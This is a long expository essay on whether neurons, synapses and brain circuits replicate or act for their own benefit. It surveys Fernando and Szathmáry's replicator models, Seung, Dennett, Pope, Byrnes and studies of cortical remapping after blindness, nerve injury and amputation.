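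*The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis* emphasizes another advantage of replication, that populations can evolve to produce better variants. Two circuits may perform equally well even though changing a connection often improves one and usually breaks the other. The first will tend to have more successful descendants, which may inherit its tendency to vary in useful ways. Edelman's degeneracy could help by supplying such pairs of circuits.

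### Adams's synapses and the mathematics of learning

A few researchers have proposed that the brain does contain replicators. In *Hebb and Darwin* (1998), the neurobiologist Paul Adams argued that synapses are replicators, with strengthening as replication and weakening as death. If a synapse that used to release one packet of its chemical signal starts to release two, Adams counts it as having copied itself. In his account, a mutation occurs when a small error in learning creates a contact with a neighbouring cell instead of strengthening the existing connection.

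If such errors were too common, they would destroy what the brain had learned, so Adams proposed a kind of proofreading. Certain cells deep in the cortex would detect when the two neurons joined by a synapse fired together and let the synapse strengthen only then.

The two halves of a doubled synapse stay together and act on the same cell, so they can't succeed or fail independently the way organisms and their offspring normally can. Adams's "mutant" contacts are closer to real offspring because they come from an existing synapse and connect to a different cell.

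Fernando and Szathmáry found a mathematical version of Adams's analogy in 2010. They compared two equations. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen had described a population of molecules that copy themselves with occasional errors while their total quantity stays constant. In words, the equation for each type of molecule is:

change in amount = correct copies + faulty copies of other types − removal

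In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja had published a modified version of Hebb's rule:

Δw = η × y × (x − y × w)

As before, x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and w is the strength of the synapse. The added term, −y × w, stops w from growing without limit.

Two synapses on one neuron are enough to show the resemblance. If their inputs are x₁ and x₂, the neuron's activity is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Leaving out η, the growth of synapse 1 is then

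x₁y = x₁²w₁ + x₁x₂w₂

The term x₁²w₁ is proportional to the synapse's own strength, just as the rate of correct copying is proportional to the number of molecules already present. The term x₁x₂w₂ is proportional to the other synapse's strength, so it behaves like faulty copying of type 2 molecules that produces type 1 molecules. The part of Oja's rule that limits growth corresponds to the removal of molecules.

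Oja's rule matches Eigen's equation only for molecules that mutate unusually often. If both inputs have an activity of 1, the neuron's equivalents of correct copying and mutation happen at the same rate, whereas in real molecules mutation is orders of magnitude rarer. The high rate is useful in a neuron because it lets synapses with related inputs strengthen together. In Oja's rule, the activity of the inputs determines the mutation rate, while Eigen's equation allows many rates. Eigen's equation can therefore reproduce Oja's rule, but the reverse is not generally true.

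Two systems can also share an equation without both containing replicators. The same formula describes the growth of bacteria and of money in a savings account, but only the bacteria replicate. Eigen's equation describes the amount of each type, and Fernando and colleagues point out that a computer can solve it without anything replicating.

Other forms of learning have the same mathematical form. In 2011 Yonatan Loewenstein showed that if synapses change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, an animal's choices follow a replicator equation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs from evidence, also has this form. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, compared with the average, just as natural selection multiplies each type's share of a population by its relative fitness. But as *Cognitive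 Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* points out, Bayesian updating only chooses among hypotheses that already exist. The paper proposes that replication with variation could explain where new ones come from.

### Calvin's hexagons and copied circuits

The neurophysiologist William Calvin, who introduced the term "Darwin machine" in 1987, looked for replicators among patterns of brain activity. In *Islands in the Mind* (1991), he argued that survival of the fittest is not enough to explain thought and language, because Darwinism is about "the copying success of patterns".

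Calvin proposed that certain pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex excite other cells in a ring half a millimetre away. When two such cells fire together, the cells at the points where their rings cross receive both signals at once and begin to fire in the same way. Many repetitions of this process would copy a pattern across the cortex in a mosaic of hexagons.

*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* objects that copying also requires reproducing the connections between neurons. If neuron A excites neuron B in the original, Calvin's mechanism could produce a new A and a new B elsewhere, but not the connection between them. Fernando and colleagues add that there is no evidence for the ring of excitation that the mechanism needs around each cell.

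Fernando, Szathmáry and their colleagues named their own proposal the neuronal replicator hypothesis. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* presents a simulation in which one layer of neurons, the parent, passes its connections to another, the child. Suppose the parent layer has a strong connection from A to B, while the corresponding neurons in the child layer, A′ and B′, have only weak connections. Copying then takes four steps:

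1. Strong fibres connect each parent neuron to its counterpart, so that A can make A′ fire and B can make B′ fire.
2. Random signals from outside stimulate the parent neurons one at a time. When a signal makes A fire, A makes B fire a moment later.
3. The fibres relay both pulses to the child layer, so A′ fires just before B′.
4. The child's synapses follow a version of Hebb's rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weaker if it fires shortly after. The connection from A′ to B′ therefore grows strong.

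The order in which the neurons fire is enough to reconstruct the parent's wiring in the child, at least in simple cases, without any signal that describes that wiring.

In more complicated circuits, the firing order can be misleading. If A excites B and B excites C, then A′ regularly fires before C′, and the child may gain a direct connection from A′ to C′ that the parent doesn't have. If two neurons excite each other, the strengthening and weakening can cancel out and both connections may disappear. With these four steps alone, the simulation correctly copied only two of 15 three-neuron circuits. When the random signals came less often, it correctly copied eight.

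The researchers added two corrections. In the first, observer cells compare each child neuron with its parent. If the child, A′, fires when its parent, A, hasn't fired in the previous 10 milliseconds, the observer cells weaken the connections that made A′ fire. If A fires but A′ doesn't, they strengthen the inputs to A′. In the second, a neuron that is excited mainly from within its own layer can pass the signal to the other layer but not to neurons in its own. This stops activity from travelling along chains of neurons and creating false clues about the wiring.

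With both corrections, copying was accurate enough for evolution. After each copy, the simulation added one random synapse to the child and compared parent and child with a target. It then replaced the worse circuit with a copy of the better one. A circuit of six neurons, with 30 possible connections, came very close to its target within 300 generations. A circuit of ten neurons, with 90 possible connections, also evolved successfully.

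The simulation shows that networks of neuron-like units can meet all three of Maynard Smith's conditions, but it relies on demanding assumptions. The layers must map perfectly one-to-one, although the researchers argue that a less exact map could also work. A single pulse must also make the next neuron fire, whereas in the cortex one pulse typically raises the chance that the next cell fires by about 0.003, and by 0.2 at most. Fernando and colleagues later removed the need for observer cells by making a child neuron fire readily only when signals from the parent layer and its own layer arrive together.

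Another problem is that the copying is too slow for most thinking. Each copy of a three-neuron circuit took 1,000 seconds of simulated time, so 300 generations would last about three and a half days. The researchers also supplied the target circuit, while a brain would have to judge each circuit by what it does.

### Copying signals instead of wiring

Copying patterns of activity could be much faster than rebuilding connections. *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis* describes candidate replicators that could copy themselves in milliseconds to minutes. In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017) built a model from attractor networks, which settle into stored patterns of activity. Whole patterns served as the replicators.

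Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, simulated networks of 1,000 neurons. Each network produced a signal that varied over time. The signal was the unit of evolution, and a network held it only temporarily. In each generation, neighbouring networks compared their signals, and the one with the best signal trained the others to reproduce it. Errors in training provided new variation.

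In one run, 100 of these networks had to find the shortest route around ten Hungarian cities, a problem with roughly a quarter of a million possible answers. They found it in 11 generations, after trying at most about 1,200 signals. On other problems, Czégel and colleagues found that the process could tolerate noise only up to a sharp limit, above which errors accumulated faster than selection could remove them and the population lost its gains. Making selection less strict caused only a gradual decline.

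This model combines selection with instruction. It selects the better signal to copy, then instructs the weaker network using a training rule that measures exactly how its signal differs from the better one and corrects the difference. A brain that worked this way would need some means of using one network's signal to correct another's this precisely.

### What recordings have and have not found

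Some experiments have found processes that a neuronal replicator would need. In 2007 J. M. Young and colleagues reported on how the visual cortex reorganizes itself. Fernando and colleagues interpret the results as one neuron's pattern of inputs being copied to another, which they regard as a minimal case of replication. This falls well short of copying a circuit, which would require reproducing the connections among several neurons. In 2010 Hope Johnson and colleagues found that networks of cortical cells grown in a dish came to reflect the timing of the stimulation they had received. This fits the idea that timing can shape connections, but the pattern came from the experimenters rather than from another circuit.

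Some memories also move from one part of the brain to another. Practice can adjust a reflex that helps the eyes follow a moving scene. The memory of that adjustment forms in the cerebellum, then shifts to a group of cells in the brainstem. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* suggests that copied connections might explain this shift, whose mechanism was unknown. But a memory can move without multiplying, and one transfer doesn't create a population of competing variants.

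In 2015 de Vladar and Szathmáry wrote that no experiment had yet verified the neuronal replicator hypothesis. Six years later, Czégel and colleagues wrote that the neural basis of replication, selection and heritable variation was still not known in advance, so researchers would need a specific hypothesis to know what to look for. No recording is known to have changed this by 2026.

Few experiments have looked for copying, and it would be easy to miss, so the lack of evidence for it isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen. Even a detailed wiring map like the one MICrONS published in 2025 can't show whether one circuit was copied from another, since similar circuits may have developed separately from similar inputs. To test for copying directly, experimenters could alter the connections in one circuit and check whether the same change appeared in a second circuit, and later in a third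 that received signals only from the second. They would also have to show that circuits that worked better were copied more often.

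## The view that neurons and circuits serve themselves

Parts of the brain could be self-serving even if they don't replicate. Some writers have described neurons, synapses or circuits as acting for their own benefit, but they mean different things by it. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, each synapse adjusts itself to increase a reward that the whole network shares. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that neurons compete for energy and influence, and the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that circuits influence behaviour in ways that keep them from being pruned. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead pictures older parts of the brain continually training the cortex.

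### Seung's hedonistic synapse

Synapses are unreliable. When a pulse arrives, a synapse sometimes releases its chemical signal and sometimes fails to. In 2003 Seung proposed that the brain uses this randomness to learn. *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020) traces the idea to A. Harry Klopf, who in 1982 described a "hedonistic neuron" that adjusts its activity to get more reward. Seung applied it to single synapses:

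1. A pulse arrives, and the synapse releases its signal with probability p.
2. The network's behaviour leads to a reward or a punishment, and one signal, R, reports this to every synapse.
3. After a reward, p rises if the synapse released its signal and falls if it failed. After a punishment, p changes the opposite way.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-optimizing learning using stochastic release plasticity*, summarize the rule in three equations:

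p = σ(q)

e = θ − p

Δq = η × e × R

Here q is the number that learning adjusts, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns it into a probability. θ is 1 if the synapse released its signal and 0 if it failed, so e measures how far the outcome differed from what was expected. When several events precede a reward, the rule adds up their effects. If q starts at 0, p is 0.5, and with η = 0.4 the four possible cases are:

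| Synapse | R | e | Change in q | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | +1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| Fails | +1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Releases | −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Fails | −1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.55 |

A single trial can mislead a synapse, because the reward also depends on what all the others did. Over many trials these accidents average out. Suppose the reward averages A when the synapse releases its signal and B when it fails. The average change in q is then

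η × [p × (1 − p) × A − (1 − p) × p × B] = η × p × (1 − p) × (A − B)

The average reward is p × A + (1 − p) × B, so it rises by A − B for each unit of p. The factor p × (1 − p) is the rate at which p rises with q. Apart from the factor η, the average change in q therefore equals the slope of the average reward with respect to q. Since every synapse follows its own slope, the network as a whole tends to increase the reward they share. Seung called this "stochastic gradient ascent". It is a noisy version of gradient descent that raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

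*Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) reaches a similar result for neurons. If each neuron acts as a separate agent that maximizes the same long-term reward, the network can reach a local optimum (a state that no small change would improve) without explicit communication between the agents.

Despite its name, a hedonistic synapse isn't selfish. If the animal gets less reward when the synapse transmits, A is smaller than B, and the rule lowers p until the synapse almost never transmits. A synapse that protected its own influence would raise p instead. The rule could still harm the animal if the reward signal favoured something bad for it, as could also happen with Edelman's value systems, but the fault would lie in the signal.

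In *Reinforcement learning in populations of spiking neurons*, Urbanczik and Senn (2008) point out a practical weakness of the rule. Learning from a shared reward slows down as the number of neurons grows, because the reward becomes a less reliable measure of what any one neuron did. They found that learning instead speeds up with more neurons if each synapse also receives feedback about the population's overall response.

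Sun and colleagues tested a variant of Seung's rule that adjusts the release probabilities directly. It performed about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method on tasks including control of a simulated humanoid body, and it came close to ordinary gradient-based training at recognizing digits. But each update in the movement tasks averaged over 10,240 random patterns of release, and some image tasks used 20,000. The researchers acknowledge that the image-task numbers may be biologically unrealistic. The rule still learned with far fewer patterns, but less well. These results show that a shared reward can coordinate many synapses, but they don't establish that real brains learn this way.

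Seung compared the randomness of synapses to genetic mutation. Fernando and colleagues classify his learning rule, like the theories of Changeux and Edelman, as selection without replication.

### Dennett's selfish neurons

In his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, Dennett explained the mind as a committee of subsystems. Each subsystem consists of simpler ones, down to some so simple that a machine could do their work. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought this was basically right but regretted the words "committee" and "machine". A computer supplies power to all its circuits, so they don't have to compete for it. He now thought that neurons do have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and that those that form more effective networks win and use the rewards to gain more influence.

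Dennett thought this selfishness had limits. He called neurons "good team players", unlike cancer cells, and wrote that they compete to stay active and influential but "do not dream of multiplying". He also didn't think neurons are conscious in any rich sense.

He credited Seung with the phrase "selfish neurons", but competition for resources differs from Seung's 2003 rule, in which all the synapses receive the same reward signal. If neurons compete for a limited supply, one neuron's gain can be another's loss, and Seung's result no longer guarantees that their combined behavior benefits the whole. The outcome depends on how closely each neuron's supply matches its contribution.

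In a later interview, quoted in Melting Asphalt's *Neurons Gone Wild*, Dennett suggested why neurons might be more competitive than other cells. All human cells descend from single-celled organisms that fended for themselves for about a billion years. Cells in a body gave up much of that independence, and Dennett compared them to domesticated animals. He proposed that "some little switch" in the genes might have made neurons "a little bit feral", like escaped farm pigs.

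Dennett offered the switch as speculation. He introduced it with "I think" and began the next step, that neurons might be motivated to take more risks, with "maybe". Conscious Entities, a philosophy blog that rejects the idea, reports that he presented it as "only the wildest of speculations". Kohn's *Meme Streak*, a review of Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, also calls it speculation that neurons retain a competitive streak from their ancestors. Dennett was more confident that we should treat neurons as small agents and ask what they gain from their work. His evidence was that areas of cortex take on new work when they lose their usual input. He argued that "unemployed" neurons receive fewer of the chemicals they need and eventually die.

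Readers challenged this argument in an online discussion, *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*. One compared the brain's reorganization to a red-black tree, a data structure whose branches stay roughly even in length. The program only applies a few local rules, yet the tree appears to aim for balance. The same reader pointed out that none of Dennett's examples shows a neuron benefiting at the person's expense. Another replied that bacteria can choose between nutrients and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria. This comparison makes goal-directed behaviour in neurons more plausible, but not behaviour that harms the brain.

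Readers also discussed where selfish behaviour would come from. Genes can be called selfish because natural selection removes those that fail to spread. One reader suggested that the death of young neurons might similarly favour cells that promote their own survival, but doubted that neurons vary enough for this to happen. Another thought that neurons vary considerably but face too little selection in one lifetime, so that selfish neurons would mainly explain some brain cancers.

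Their second objection is the stronger one. Many young neurons differ genetically, as the October 2026 study of single-cell genomes found, although most of the abnormal cells disappear. But selection among cells that don't divide can achieve very little. If 40 percent of a population dies, a trait that guaranteed survival would become at most 1.67 times as common, and the increase would stop there because the survivors leave no offspring. If the survivors' offspring replaced the dead each time, 20 such rounds could make a very rare trait about 27,000 times as common.

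This objection doesn't rule out Dennett's genetic switch, which would have evolved through selection among animals and could affect every neuron at once. But such a switch would probably have spread because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so any competition it caused among neurons would tend to benefit the brain.

Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, accept that neurons are more like agents than Dennett had once thought. They cite evidence that neurons do much more than switch on and off. Some release chemicals that affect whole networks, and some pass RNA to other neurons. They think this creates a problem for Dennett's method of dividing the mind into ever simpler subsystems. A network that helps a person remember might predict some property of its input that appears nowhere in a psychologist's account of memory. That would make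 the brain harder to explain, but a network can track something the person doesn't care about without having interests that conflict with the person's.

Melting Asphalt extends the argument from neurons to larger modules. It suggests that a module has a stake in keeping its job because its neurons wither if the module loses that job. But the essay's own example of visual cortex adapting to Braille shows that neurons can survive by changing jobs. Keeping a neuron alive may not preserve its module, so an argument for selfish circuits needs a different basis.

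### Pope's argument from pruning

Pope based such an argument on pruning, in an online discussion of how human values relate to the brain's reward system. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The brain slowly prunes circuits that it doesn't use.
2. Some circuits influence behaviour in ways that lead the brain to use them again.
3. These circuits last longer than circuits without such an influence.
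4. Therefore, most of the circuits that a brain retains have something like self-preservation.

Pope then described most brain circuits as mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for learned parts that pursue their own goals, and thought the circuits' goals include being kept by the brain.

One of his examples was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. It could produce far more reward than ordinary life, yet many people dislike the idea. Pope regarded a person's values as strategies the brain has learned for getting reward. If wireheading worked much better, the brain would no longer need those strategies, so the circuits behind them steer the person away from it.

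Pope also used the argument to explain conflicts between earlier and later values. Suppose someone learns as a child not to steal and later encounters utilitarianism, which might approve of robbing a bank if the money made more people happy. The older circuit could keep its control over decisions about theft by stopping the person from adopting utilitarianism, by limiting it to other questions, such as which charity to support, or by adding a rule against stealing to it. Pope thought this helped explain why values change less easily with age.

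The first premise has some support. More active axons have an advantage at the neuromuscular junction, and more active interneurons are more likely to survive. But these findings concern individual cells and connections. A synapse can belong to many circuits, so pruning may not keep or remove a circuit as a unit.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. The brain may use a circuit constantly even if the circuit does nothing to promote its own use. Circuits that detect edges, for example, are active whenever a person looks around. Suppose that 1 percent of circuits do promote their own use, and that pruning spares all of them but removes half of the others. The self-promoting circuits would still make up only about 2 percent of the total. Unless learning had already made them common, pruning would have to remove about 99 percent of the other circuits for them to become a majority.

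A circuit that promotes its own use does not necessarily harm the animal. For example, a circuit that recognizes ripe fruit may lead an animal to a fruit tree, where the brain uses the circuit again. Such a circuit would satisfy the second test for a self-serving subsystem but not the third.

People's reluctance to wirehead has simpler explanations. One person in the discussion suggested that wireheading would leave people vulnerable and so reduce their pleasure later. Pope replied that it still wouldn't be a good outcome if an AI guaranteed the pleasure. But ordinary values can explain the refusal even then. Someone who cares about their friends will reject a life without them, whether or not the circuits behind that care tend to preserve themselves. We would also expect the conflict over stealing if people simply judged new ideas by their existing beliefs.

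Many adults happily give up long division once they have a calculator. If most circuits resisted being abandoned, people should cling to practised skills like this one even when those skills no longer matter to them.

Pope acknowledged that his account was a simplification. He wrote that the brain seems to assemble a somewhat different circuit for each input, so its "agents" may be more like clusters of similar circuits than separate things. This makes it harder to meet the first test, which requires a part that one can identify over time.

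In 2022 Pope and Alex Turner published a fuller account of human values, called shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. If a baby drinks juice and finds it rewarding, the baby's brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. Over time the baby acquires a "juice shard", which favours plans that lead to juice whenever juice seems available.

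The theory kept Pope's idea that values are many learned parts that form in particular contexts and negotiate with one another. It also kept the idea that people may avoid wireheading because their existing values don't favour it. But it relies on reinforcement rather than pruning to explain how these parts form, and it treats most shards as fairly simple, not as planners that try to survive.

A shard can still contribute indirectly to its own survival. A parent would probably refuse a pill that stopped them caring about their child, because they can foresee that the child would suffer. Refusing preserves the shard behind that care, but the parent is trying to protect the child. Shard theory can thus explain why people defend some of their values, and it doesn't need to assume that circuits in general act to avoid being pruned.

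### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) distinguishes two ways to produce a system that pursues goals. In one, an outer process searches through many possible programs, scores how each performs and keeps improving the best. Evolution did something like this with whole brains. In the other, a single learning system runs continuously while a second system monitors and corrects it. Byrnes thinks the brain works in this second way during a person's life, with older structures steering the neocortex, the large, layered part of the cortex that he credits with planning and modelling the world.

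For example, when someone tries a new food and loves it, the older structures send a signal that gives the neocortex the goal of eating that food again. The neocortex can then make elaborate plans to get it. This is close to Edelman's account of value systems, but Byrnes's steering system can also respond to learned concepts.

This needs explaining, because genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a concept. *Inner alignment in the brain*, also by Byrnes, uses fear of spiders as an example. A simple visual system in the midbrain detects a dark, scuttling shape and makes the person flinch. The neocortex also receives signals about the spider and the reaction, and learns to predict the reaction. Eventually, just imagining a spider can make the heart race.

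In a later version of the theory, described in the magazine Asterisk, circuits called Thought Assessors make the connection. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning system and predicts one response of the steering system, such as flinching or laughing. Inputs that don't help the prediction lose their influence. The steering system can then use the prediction to respond to a learned idea that it cannot recognize directly, such as embarrassment in front of a colleague.

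In Byrnes's account, connections compete to accurately predict a response that a different system produces. An input can't gain an advantage just by being active more often. The account therefore gives much less reason than Pope's to expect rival circuits that act to preserve themselves, although it doesn't rule them out.

Asterisk cites several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which would be expected if these regions held many detailed, inherited instructions. But these regions also control hormones and basic bodily functions, which might require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the tutor's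 song, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. These findings support the idea that brains use many specialized training signals, but they are not direct evidence for Thought Assessors. Asterisk acknowledges that the details are far from validated and that testing them could require large brain-mapping projects.

The learning system may also resist being steered. Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids a drug for fear of becoming addicted, knowing that taking it would create a new goal. The person's current goals lead to their own preservation here, much as Pope described, but the whole planning system preserves them, and the person benefits.

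In the discussion below the article, Byrnes added that he doesn't feel this way about all his goals. He would commit to changing his own brain if he had to in order to keep finding it fulfilling to make the world better, but he doesn't mind that he might stop enjoying chocolate. One person's introspection is limited evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most retained circuits try to preserve themselves.

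Byrnes's account allows for a learned response that lasts by avoiding correction. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, he suggests that exposure therapy might teach the neocortex to trigger a feeling of safety just as the fear of a spider begins. The calm response would earn a reward and cut off the fear before it could bring a penalty. This helps when the spider is harmless but could be dangerous when it is venomous. Byrnes offered this only as a guess, and he later withdrew the reward rule it depended on.

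## Do neurons or brain areas act against the whole?

Cells gain little by harming the body they belong to, and neurons gain less than most, so a neuron that benefits itself by harming the brain is unlikely. Better candidates for parts that act against the whole are patterns that form within one lifetime, such as an area of cortex that expands into a neighbouring area, or a patch of brain that starts epileptic seizures.

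### Why neurons cooperate

All the neurons in a brain descend from one fertilized egg, so they carry nearly the same genes. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed why this matters. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the share of genes that the two have in common by descent. Between full siblings r is 0.5, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between two cells of one body r is close to 1, and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

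A mature neuron also leaves no descendants, whatever it does. Its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's reproductive cells, so a gene that made neurons take resources at the animal's expense would tend to become rarer. Brain tumours and mobile DNA that copies itself to new places in the genome escape this control, but they are failures of cells and genes, not of circuits.

The argument is weaker for connections and patterns of firing, which form anew in each brain. Natural selection can favour a general rule, such as Hebb's rule or competition for survival factors, because it works well in most animals, but the same rule may still do harm in a particular brain.

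### Changes in the map of the hand

Dennett based his case for competitive neurons partly on an experiment in which Merzenich joined two of a monkey's fingers. According to the account quoted in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, the cortical areas for the two fingers soon shrank, freeing cortex for other uses, and recovered when the fingers were separated again.

The published results differ from the shrinkage and recovery that Dennett described. *Cortical Representational Plasticity* (Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues, 1988) describes an adult owl monkey whose third and fourth fingers had been joined for seven months. The usual sharp border between the cortical areas for the two fingers had broken down, and cells across a broad zone responded to both. After the researchers separated the fingers, nearly all the cells they recorded in that zone still responded to both. The two areas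 had merged, and neither finger had gained cortex that the other lost. Hebb's rule offers a simple explanation, since joined fingers touch things at the same time.

The winner and loser are clearer when a nerve is cut. In *Topographic reorganization of somatosensory cortical areas 3b and 1 in adult monkeys* (1983), Merzenich's group cut the median nerve, which serves much of the palm side of the hand, and tied it off so that it couldn't grow back. Two to nine months later, the cortex that had responded to this nerve responded instead to the surrounding skin, including the backs of the fingers. The review *Adult neuroplasticity employs developmental mechanisms* calls these experiments conclusive evidence that the adult map can change substantially.

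Merzenich and colleagues report that the change begins almost at once, and that cells throughout the deprived area usually respond to other skin within a few days. But when monkeys lost two fingers, part of the deprived cortex stayed silent, and no patch of skin shifted its place in the map by more than about 0.7 millimetres. The researchers suggested that the incoming axons already spread well beyond the cells they normally excite. In cats, a drug that blocks inhibition made the area of skin that excites a cell about eight times larger, which supports the idea that many existing connections usually have no visible effect.

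While a nerve is silent, the monkey loses nothing if signals from other skin excite the cells that nerve used to excite, but it would lose something if the nerve grew back and could no longer excite them. The review *Plasticity of the Central Nervous System Involving Peripheral Nerve Transfer* reports that the original map can return after complete regeneration, although some rearrangement may persist.

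In people, nerves often regrow in a disorderly way. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) scanned 21 patients with surgically repaired hand nerves and 30 healthy people while a device vibrated against their fingertips. On average, the patients' fingers produced patterns of activity as distinct as those in healthy people, but the relations between the patterns had changed, most clearly for the middle finger. Weber and colleagues think this is probably because regrowing fibres reached the wrong places in the hand, and that the cortical circuitry may be largely stable. They found no credible link between the altered maps and the patients' impairments. These findings don't suggest that neighbouring inputs keep their share of cortex at the person's expense.

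### Touch in the visual cortex

*Using structural and functional brain imaging to uncover how the brain adapts* describes scans from the 1990s that showed strong activity in the visual cortex of blind people as they read Braille. Activity alone doesn't prove that the area helps with reading. Better evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts a small region of the brain with magnetic pulses. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, TMS over the visual cortex made people who had been blind from an early age worse at identifying Braille, but had no such effect on sighted people. One blind woman, an expert Braille reader, could no longer read it after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

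The benefit may not be general. *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues) describes a person known as S, who can read both magnified print and Braille. Touching Braille characters activated parts of S's visual cortex, but those parts were not causally involved in telling the characters apart. Even so, using cortex that receives little visual input does S no obvious harm.

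Dennett also cited blindfold experiments, which lasted five days, not the eight weeks he said. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 47 sighted adults to two groups. One group wore blindfolds from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, and the other wore them only for testing and touch training. Everyone studied Braille for four to six hours a day and played touch games for two more.

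On day five the blindfolded group made errors on about 24 percent of Braille characters, compared with 30 percent in the other group. The groups did not differ on simpler tests of touch. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation Does Not Enhance Passive Tactile Spatial Acuity* reports a similar negative result for touch when the finger stays still.

Brain scans of 32 of the participants showed that on day five, touch excited part of the visual cortex more in the blindfolded group. The difference was not significant on day one or three, or 24 hours after the blindfolds came off. The researchers chose this region because it differed on day five, so they probably overestimated the effect on that day. But a separate experiment with the other 15 people supports the result. On day five, disrupting the visual cortex with TMS raised the blindfolded group's error rate from 21 to 29 percent and had no significant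 effect on the others.

A day after the blindfolds came off, TMS no longer affected Braille reading in either group, and the blindfolded group read about as well as before. Their normal vision had returned within 45 minutes. Whatever connections had carried touch signals to the visual cortex lost their influence once that influence could interfere with sight.

### How much cortex really changes hands?

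In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists have misread many of these findings. They use "reorganization" to mean that an area receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation on it, and thereby affects behaviour. They think most famous examples show only that existing connections became stronger or weaker.

Part of the problem is how researchers draw maps. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger. A map that labels each patch by its strongest input assigns it to the index finger. If an anaesthetic then blocks the index finger, the label changes to "middle finger", although the response to the middle finger is still 6. In one brain-scanning experiment, blocking the index finger appeared to let its neighbours take over its area. But when the researchers left the index finger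 out of their analysis of scans made before the block, they got a statistically identical map.

Makin and Krakauer also doubt that the visual cortex takes on a new function when it responds to touch. One area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds to the feel of hand shapes in people born blind, so its function seems to stay the same. Sighted people may also use visual areas for touch. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* followed 29 sighted adults through a nine-month course in reading Braille by touch, after which they averaged about six words a minute. Makin and Krakauer note that sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate an area normally associated with printed words.

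They also cite children born with dense cataracts. Some had surgery as late as age 12 and could see something immediately, and they even experienced ordinary visual illusions. Their visual cortex could still be used for vision after years without normal sight.

Their definition of reorganization is so strict that a part could gain influence without meeting it, just by strengthening connections it already has. But their evidence shows the gains are often smaller and easier to reverse than words like "takeover" suggest.

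Amputation is a more direct test. Earlier studies had compared amputees with other people, which can't show how one person's map changes. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm, and again three and six months afterwards. It scanned one participant again after a year and a half and another after five years. In the scanner, the participants moved their lips and tried to move individual fingers, including those of the missing hand, which they could still feel.

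The maps hardly changed. A computer program trained on finger movements from before the operation could recognize attempts to make the same movements afterwards. Its accuracy was about 90 percent for two participants and 67 percent for the third, all well above chance. Lip activity did not spread into the hand area, although earlier work had led researchers to expect it would. The three participants' maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost a hand or arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

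The study included only three people, all adults, and other researchers have reported remapping in children. Some of its analyses also showed slightly less distinct finger patterns after amputation. The monkey results can still be right, because the experimenters touched only the remaining skin and could not ask a monkey to move a missing finger. Cells may begin to respond to neighbouring skin while the old map survives. That survival also counts against Dennett's suggestion that neurons that lose their usual function eventually die.

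The view that competition in the cortex is harmless is hardest to defend in the case of kittens raised with one eye closed, which still see poorly through that eye after it opens. In 1976 Kenneth Kratz, Peter Spear and Douglas Smith found that when they removed the other eye in adulthood, several times as many cortical cells responded to the deprived eye. Input from the other eye had evidently been suppressing input from the deprived one.

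This comes close to a part that keeps its position by harming the whole. However, most cells still didn't respond to the deprived eye, so suppression explains only some of the loss. Makin and Krakauer also cite work in which kittens regained much of their sight when they could use both eyes together. If suppression alone kept the favoured eye dominant, letting that eye see should have preserved its advantage. Its dominance may persist largely because the early period when connections change easily has ended.

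### Does dreaming defend the visual cortex?

The neuroscientists David Eagleman and Don Vaughn think rapid takeover is a serious enough threat that evolution produced a defence against it. *The Defensive Activation Theory* (2021) cites an experiment in which touch began to excite the primary visual cortex after only 40 to 60 minutes of blindfolding. Darkness deprives the brain of sight every night, while hearing and touch continue. Eagleman and Vaughn propose that dreaming keeps the visual cortex active so that the other senses can't take it over.

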